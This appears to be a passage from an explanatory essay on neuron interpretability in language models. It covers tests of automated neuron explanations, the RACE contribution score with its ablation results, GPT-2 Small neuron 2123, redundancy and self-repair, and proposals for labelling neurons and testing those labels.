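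Researchers tested explanations of individual neurons in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired on them. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases. Then they searched for text on which each neuron fired and found that only half of it fit the explanation. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

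The original scores did not predict the new results (the correlation was −0.1). Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", and one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001". About 99.5% of the time, none of the five random excerpts would contain "2001", and the explanation would get a perfect score even though it is wrong about "2001". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows more generally that scores based on a mix of top and random examples fail simple checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow, as do several other common scores.

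Huang and colleagues' test counts any activation above zero as firing, which is strict in one respect, since a GPT-2 neuron with an activation of 0.01 hardly affects the residual stream. Some of the explanations may therefore describe strong activations well and fail only on weak ones. That would still be a problem for anyone who used them as complete descriptions.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations identified neurons that the model uses. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model output 2001. For tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, they swapped the activations of sets of neurons whose explanations fit the task. Except for numbers, these sets did about as well as random ones. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept did much better, so the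 model did have neurons with a causal role, but the explanations failed to identify them.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. Some neurons do have this kind of effect, such as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large. But the researchers who found it searched for neurons with a large effect on the choice between " a" and " an", rather than starting from a description of what makes a neuron fire.

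### How consistently a neuron contributes

A method from August 2026 measures consistency without asking what a neuron means. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output across a whole domain, such as programming. At each token, a feed-forward neuron's contribution is

e = a × (w_out · d)

where a is its activation and d is the direction of the layer's total output, scaled to length 1. The value is positive if the neuron pushes the same way as the layer as a whole and negative if it pushes against it. Apart from any constant bias, the contributions of all the neurons add up to the length of the layer's output.

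RACE then estimates each neuron's average contribution and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The resulting score is the value that the true average exceeds with 95% probability, or zero if that value is negative. The score is therefore higher for neurons with large, steady contributions than for those with a few large spikes.

How much the score favours steady neurons depends on the number of tokens. Suppose two neurons both contribute 0.2 on average, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. After 100 tokens, their scores are 0.17 and 0. After 100,000 tokens, they are 0.20 and 0.19, although the second neuron still pushes against the layer almost half the time if its contributions follow a bell curve. The scores converge because the penalty measures uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with more tokens even though each neuron's variability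 stays the same. With a large sample, the score is therefore close to the average contribution.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B by their scores on answers to programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. They excluded neurons that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, then zeroed the top 1% in each feed-forward layer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
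|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | programming | 82.3% | 3.2% |
| HumanEval+ | programming | 83.5% | 1.2% |
| MATH-500 | maths | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| AMC | maths | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPQA | science | 45.5% | 52.5% |

The neurons matter much more to programming than to general knowledge. The method also worked for a narrower behaviour, the use of comprehensions, which are an optional shorthand in Python. Zeroing ten neurons per layer cut the number of MBPP+ answers containing a comprehension from 55 to 16, and most of those 16 were still correct.

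In a less selective version, the researchers zeroed five neurons per layer without excluding any. Accuracy on HumanEval+ fell to zero, but accuracy on MBPP+, the benchmark they had used to choose the neurons, fell only to 74.3%. A general loss of programming ability should have sharply lowered both scores. The neurons may instead have handled something particular to HumanEval+, such as the format of its prompts or answers.

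These experiments removed sets of neurons, so they don't show that any single neuron has a stable role. A high RACE score doesn't show this either, because the direction of the layer's output changes from token to token. A neuron could make "again" less likely at one token and more likely at another, and still contribute positively both times if the rest of the layer did the same. RACE measures how consistently a neuron contributes to its layer's output, which is useful for finding neurons to remove but not for labeling their roles.

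### A readable neuron with almost no effect

Neuron 2123 in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small has an unusually clear firing pattern. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) found seven other neurons in this layer that are active on most tokens. Neuron 2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven is active, and on 0.5% when all seven are. Balogh tried 1,000 random groups of neurons with similar firing rates, and the largest difference in any of them was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for this group.

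The pattern also indicates when the layer is useful. Removing the layer's output raises perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 16.9% overall, by 43.3% where none of the seven neurons is active, and by 10.1% where all of them are. Neuron 2123 does not seem to switch the layer's processing on, since zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, however many of the seven are active. Forcing it on where all seven are active has no measurable effect either. Balogh compares the neuron to a display that counts votes, since removing the display doesn't change the election.

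Balogh's follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, names 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and treats the other 3,040 or so as a group that can't be interpreted individually. The named neurons are the seven "consensus" neurons and 20 others, in three groups, that Balogh calls an exception handler. The table shows how perplexity changed from the intact model's 31.79 when Balogh zeroed each group.

| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Share of output size | Perplexity | Change (95% interval) |
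|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | shifts the prediction towards common function words | 54% | 31.86 | +0.2% (0.1 to 0.4) |
| Differentiators | 10 | suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | 23% | 32.20 | +1.3% (0.9 to 1.7) |
| Specialists | 5 | detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | 31.69 | −0.3% (−0.6 to −0.1) |
| All three groups | 20 | | | 32.44 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.5) |

(The shares are for tokens on which neuron 2123, itself a member of the Core, fires strongly.)

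The Core produces more than half of the output on these tokens, but removing it barely worsens the model's predictions. The Differentiators produce less than half as much as the Core, yet removing them worsens predictions about six times as much. Output size is therefore a poor guide to importance. The model even predicts slightly better without the Specialists, although paragraph boundaries are easy to recognise and the Specialists' label may well be right.

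Zeroing the Core raises perplexity by 2.4% where few of the consensus neurons are active and lowers perplexity by 0.4% where many are. The average effect is close to zero because the second situation is much more common. A single figure for a neuron's importance can therefore mislead, as a single label can.

All these findings come from one small 2019 model running on Wikipedia articles, and even there the details aren't settled. One paper reports that neuron 2123 fires strongly on 6.2% of tokens and the other reports 11.3%, though both define strong firing as an activation above 1. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large, didn't find it, and suggests that it may arise only in models with few neurons per layer. But the published result for Medium is for neuron 2123 of layer 11, which is only halfway through that model's 24 layers, and neuron numbers don't correspond between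 models. Balogh predicts a similar structure in the last layer of deeper models, which is a better place to look, but hasn't tested this.

### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation can also miss a neuron's effect because other neurons do the same thing. Suppose two near-duplicate neurons each add 2 to the logit of "district", and without them "council" would lead by 1. With both active, "district" leads by 3 and, if these are the only two candidate words, has a probability of 95%. Removing either neuron reduces the lead to 1 and the probability to 73%, but the model's answer stays the same. Removing both reduces the probability to 27% and changes the answer. Anyone who ablated one neuron at a time and looked only at the answers would conclude that neither mattered.

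This kind of redundancy is probably common, since Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons. Balogh's ablations suggest that groups of neurons are also partly redundant with one another. The changes in perplexity from zeroing the three groups separately add up to 0.38, but zeroing all 20 neurons together raises perplexity by 0.65.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron, which researchers call self-repair. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may be one mechanism, because they tend to fire when the tokens they suppress are likely. Suppose a prediction neuron raises the scores of years by 1, which causes a suppression neuron in a later layer to lower them by 0.6. If a researcher ablates the prediction neuron, the 0.6 reduction disappears too, so the scores fall by only 0.4 rather than 1.

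Researchers can measure the hidden part by holding the later neurons at their original activations during the ablation. The scores then fall by the full 1. This drop measures what the neuron writes, while the drop in the ordinary ablation measures how much the model depends on the neuron.

Self-repair can't explain the result for neuron 2123, because the neuron is in the last layer and only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Redundancy is more plausible, because the five Core neurons nearly always fire together and push towards the same words, so the other four could easily make up for its loss. But zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%, so anything else doing the same job must be outside the Core. Balogh believes that the residual stream already favours these words before the layer adds anything.

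### Conditions, separate labels and groups

One way to keep individual labels is to state the conditions under which each applies. Neuron 31.9634 would then be described as lowering "again" when the stream contains signs both for and against it, and raising it slightly when it is plausible but not yet strongly predicted. This description is more accurate than "depletion neuron". For gated neurons, the signs of the gate and input products are natural conditions to use. But a researcher who can add conditions freely can make any label fit the examples already collected, so a condition should be kept only if it also holds on new text.

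It is simpler to give each neuron separate labels for its input, its output and its effect on the model than to choose a single role. Neuron 2123 would get "fires when the seven common neurons are silent", "promotes function words" and "no measurable effect alone". There is some evidence that input and output labels capture different information. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) shows that descriptions based on activating text often miss a feature's effect on the output, and that combining them with output-based descriptions works best on tests of both input and output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation but whose inputs have no simple description. Both papers are about features in general, but the argument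 applies equally to neurons.

Separate labels don't solve the problem of context, since the "again" neuron has one set of output weights that works in both directions. They also don't settle how to describe neurons that matter only together, for which a group may be the better unit. Zeroing a set of neurons avoids the problem of redundancy within the set, and the largest and most specific effects in the *RACE* experiments came from sets.

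But groups of neurons can make a label look better than it is. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neurons' activations whether a phrase fitted an explanation. They compared neurons that had matching explanations with neurons selected at random, using a score that accounts for both false positives and false negatives (1 is perfect).

| Neurons in the group | Matching explanations | Random neurons |
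|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A classifier identifies the concept more accurately from the larger group, but it does almost as well with 16 random neurons. Given enough neurons, a classifier can extract a concept even if none of them specialises in it. To test whether a group specialises in a concept, researchers therefore need to compare it with random groups of the same size, and preferably ablate it as well.

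It seems best to give individual neurons separate labels with stated conditions, and to use groups of neurons for claims about what a model depends on. A single label is still reasonable for a neuron like 28.4737, whose weights and strongest activations indicate the same role. Researchers have examined too few neurons in this detail to estimate how common such cases are.

### Predicting ablations on new text

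The disagreement would be easier to resolve if researchers committed to their labels before testing them. They could randomly sample neurons from every layer, not just the clearest ones, and study them on one body of text. For each neuron, they would record what makes it fire, which tokens it makes more or less likely, and under what conditions. They would then predict what ablating the neuron should do on new text from several sources, such as novels, code and conversations.

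Ablating the "again" neuron would test whether its label needs conditions. If the conditional label is right, ablation should raise the probability of "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next and lower it slightly after "once". If the probability rose in both places, the simpler label "suppresses 'again'" would be enough.

Researchers should also compare each prediction with one made from the label of another neuron in the same layer with a similar firing rate. Otherwise, a vague label could succeed just because many neurons have similar effects. To distinguish an idle neuron from one that other neurons can replace, researchers would ablate it alone, then together with its near-duplicates, and repeat both tests with later layers held fixed.

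If single labels predicted the results nearly as well as conditional ones for most neurons, most neurons could be given one role. If only conditional labels worked, the families would describe what neurons do in particular contexts. If labels predicted the results only when researchers ablated whole groups, the group would be the right thing to classify.
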